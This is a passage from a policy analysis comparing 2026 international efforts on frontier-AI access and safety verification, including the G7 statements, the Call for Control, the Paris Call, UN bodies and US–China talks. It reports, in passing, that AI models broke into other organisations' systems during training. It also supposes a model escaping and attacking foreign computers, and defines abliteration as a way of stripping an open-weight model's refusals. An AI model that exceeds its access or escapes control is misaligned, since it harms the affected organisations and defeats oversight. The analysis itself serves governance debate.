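
The ministers' statement mentions a dedicated high-level group, but only as one option among several. The group could coordinate the G7's response to a serious and fast-moving problem with a frontier model. The G7 now has four separate groups for such matters, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, cyber risks to finance, and foreign policy. If criminals used a jailbroken model to attack banks in several countries, all four might have to deal with it. If the high-level group had existed in June, the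 allies would have had a forum in which to object to the American order, although they could not have overturned it.

The ministers want to use existing arrangements, including the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Developers voluntarily report how they follow a code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers on its website. The number of organisations that reported rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so the number from other countries doubled from 12 to 24.

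Standard questions make companies easier to compare, but the developers write the answers themselves, so the reports are not an independent check on their safety claims. A "Friends Group" of 69 countries and the EU supports the process, which gives it a much wider reach than the G7, but a country can join even if none of its developers submit reports.

Canada has asked for something stronger. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. The comparison suggests a weaker body than Solomon described, because the Financial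 Stability Board makes recommendations to national authorities and does not test banks' products before sale. Four weeks later, the G7 ministers agreed to nothing stronger than the optional coordinating group.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, around the UN General Assembly. Press counts of the signatories differ. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The president's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in a version from the Dutch government. The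 text was open to new signatories, so another country may have joined in between.

The signatories include Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as countries outside the West such as Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. But neither producer state signed, and Britain, France, Japan and India didn't either.

The Call asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with "sufficient" access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. This is the strongest language on testing in any of the declarations, but it is addressed to companies, when only governments can make testing mandatory for everyone. The leaders who signed the Call did not promise to pass a law requiring such testing. The Call also does not define "sufficient" access, much as the EU's Code of Practice does not define "appropriate access".

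Governments and regional organisations are supposed to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". With that access, Kenya, whose president signed, could get help judging a foreign developer's claims.

Finally, the Call asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The conditional treaty described earlier could force a pause, but the Call proposes only a meeting of governments. That may be all they could agree on in September, and a meeting could still help them respond quickly to a new capability.

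The Call addresses access to the models only by saying that stronger oversight should not leave some countries further behind in benefiting from AI. This could be an argument against a rule that shut poorer countries out, but it does not oblige anyone to give them access to the models.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting in Paris at which governments and companies signed the same text. The Call for Control had earlier made demands of developers, some of whom made promises at the meeting.

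The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six states and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Japan's Sakana AI, which was on the first list. Four civil society groups also backed the text, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

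Five of the nine states had already signed the Call for Control. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission support at least one of the two texts.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but Macron overstated the outcome when he announced commitments from everyone. None of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models is on either list.

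#### What the signatories promised

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This is probably the most useful promise in the text for countries that cannot test models themselves.

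The value of a public repository depends on who decides what counts as sensitive, which the text does not specify. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the best evidence in METR's October assessment. A repository could also spoil some tests by revealing the questions, so it would work better for sharing methods and results.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets one evaluator prompt its model for a few days could say that it already complies. This commitment is much weaker than the mandatory testing in the Call for Control, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while no company signed the Call.

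Another promise is that developers will set up mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than some existing laws. It covers the stage at which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which EU law may not cover because of its research exemption. The promise does not cover weights that other people have downloaded.

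In the Call, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, including by abliteration (altering the weights so that the model stops refusing requests). The Call then adds that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving. No signatory promises to test a model more carefully before publishing its weights. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and another signatory, Hugging Face, hosts open models from many developers, so some signatories might have refused to sign stronger wording.

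The signatory governments' firmest commitment is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Staff may know about a missing safeguard that an outside evaluator would never find, so these channels could improve the evidence for safety claims at little cost. The signatories are much more cautious about incidents, where they recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses a border, but do not propose a rule.

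Access gets the least attention. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, opens with the hope of AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", but none of its three commitments deals with the supply of models. The closest it comes is a sentence about making evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions.

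Another difference between the published versions is that the French and Dutch texts list verification among the areas where the participants agreed that results were urgent, while the Canadian text leaves it out. This makes little practical difference because the word appears only in the summary of the discussion. No version explains how one government could verify what another's developers are doing.

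#### Does it lack teeth?

The French group CeSIA says that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. This criticism is fair. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so where a country has none, a developer has nothing to comply with. The text sets no deadline or penalty, and it assigns no organisation to check whether anyone keeps the promises. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission far more power over developers than the Call does.

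A defender of the voluntary text could answer that fewer companies would have signed a binding one, and that negotiating it could have taken years. Some of the promises are also specific enough to check. By the end of 2027, outsiders should be able to see whether the repository exists, whether the published findings can be compared, and whether governments have opened the channels for whistleblowers. If none of this has happened, it will be hard to argue that the voluntary text was a useful first step.

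### The UN and the evaluation institutes

The UN has the widest membership of any body working on AI governance. Its Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July was the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Highlights Trust-Based AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) reports that heads of government, companies and independent experts also took part.

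At the meeting, the EU argued that countries need the skills and systems to evaluate and question AI as well as deploy it. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, it also wanted governments to treat AI infrastructure as a matter of public interest, not only of market access. Both points would help countries without frontier developers, but they were the EU's position, not an outcome of the meeting.

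The General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel alongside the Dialogue. The panel reviews existing research for governments and may help countries agree on how serious a risk is, but it does not test models and cannot make a developer hand one over.

National institutes such as AISI do the testing and cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU said that such institutes would share good practice and evaluation data and work towards compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More than two years after that voluntary promise, the signatories in Paris were still promising to establish a common framework. Progress has been slow partly for scientific reasons, since AISI itself says that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

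Agreements between pairs of countries have been more practical. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will exchange information about frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and use Five Eyes intelligence alliance channels for sensitive reports. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. This is a small step towards mutual recognition, though neither country has agreed to accept the other's test results as its own.

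Intelligence channels make it easier for governments to share details that would help an attacker, but most of the world doesn't get that information. South Africa and Kenya signed the Call for Control but are not in the Five Eyes, so they would have to rely on whatever Britain and Canada chose to publish.

A month later Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). They will explore sharing good practice in testing and cooperating on computing infrastructure, including secure hosting for public services. Cooperation on infrastructure could make both countries less dependent on hosted foreign models. The statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

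### The United States, China and the G20

Neither the United States nor China signed the September or November texts, so the talks between them may matter more for frontier models than either declaration. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if a model escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it would not let either side check a safety claim before an accident.

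Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

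China's offers to developing countries have been mostly about access, and it is unclear whether WAICO, the organisation it announced in July, will have any part in testing models.

Chinese experts are also interested in checking developers' safety claims. The 2026 report from the World Internet Conference recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable, check whether developers keep their commitments, report incidents jointly, and make evaluation tools available to more countries. These recommendations resemble the Paris Call. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect contributed to the report and then backed the Paris Call. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud also contributed to the report. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, but it suggests that there is already some basis for a shared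 approach to testing.

Britain hopes to bring the two sides together when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, although Britain did not sign the Call for Control that week. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

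The G20 is a promising place to seek a compact because the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it works by consensus, so any member could weaken or block the text, including Argentina, whose president opposes regulating AI in advance. Britain may have to choose between a compact with specific checks and one that every member signs.

### The call for a moratorium

Some groups outside government want much stricter limits. In September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In Japan, Communist members of parliament asked their government to press other countries to pause or ban frontier development. 春夏冬 observes that the G7 ministers were discussing how to manage frontier AI across borders,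 not whether to stop it.

The slow progress since Seoul is a good argument for a moratorium. Developers release a new generation of models every few months, while governments have taken years to move from one promise of common testing to the next. A moratorium is the consistent policy if people should not use a model until someone has tested it properly and nobody has agreed on a proper test.

A moratorium would need the United States and China, the countries that have been least willing to sign anything. They did not join two declarations that would have required almost nothing of them, so they are unlikely to accept a halt that could end their lead. Without them, a moratorium would mostly bind countries that have no frontier developers.

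### Where access and checking meet

The table compares what each text or body offers.

| Text or body | Who is in | What it offers on access | What it offers on checking | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 "trusted partners" idea (June 2026) | G7 leaders discussed it | Approved countries or companies could use advanced American models | No check on the models reported | No, it did not become a public commitment |
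| G7 digital ministers' statement (October 2026) | The G7 countries and the EU | No promise of supply reported | Coordinated information on risks and incidents, with a high-level group as an option | No |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | 31 organisations report, and 69 countries and the EU support the process | No promise of supply | Developers report on their own practices | No |
| Canada's "technology stability board" | Canada has raised it with other governments | Nothing announced | Evaluation of models before release | It does not exist yet |
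| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No wider gap in the benefits of AI, and help with evaluation for every region | Mandatory testing, access for evaluators and a possible international institution | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine states and nine or ten companies | AI "widely available to all", in the opening sentence only | A common framework, published findings and independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No |
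| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All UN members, and 40 panel members | A forum where countries can ask for it | Reviews of research, but no tests of models | No |
| Network of evaluation institutes | National institutes | Possibly wider access to methods and results | Shared testing methods | No |
| Britain's partnerships with Canada and Norway | Three countries | Possible cooperation with Norway on computing infrastructure | Shared information, and possibly coordinated tests with Canada | The Norwegian statement expressly does not |
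| WAICO | 29 founding members | China has offered developing countries training | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China talks (September and November 2026) | The United States and China | Nothing announced | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | No binding commitment announced |
| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Britain will propose it to the G20 | "Beneficial use", with details to come | Disclosure of risks and independent checks | Governments have not yet agreed a text |

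The Paris Call comes closest to tying access to verification, because its signatories say they want independent evaluation to build trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". But a supplier does not have to offer a model to anyone just because it passes an evaluation, and can still withdraw it later. The Call for Control links the two more loosely, by asking for stronger oversight that does not leave poorer countries further behind.

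The British–Norwegian statement and the plan for the Manchester Compact do no more than mention access and the checking of developers' safety claims. The G7 ministers' statement, the Hiroshima framework and Canada's proposal are about checking. The "trusted partners" scheme would have made access depend on whether the US government trusted the customer, regardless of whether anyone had verified the model.
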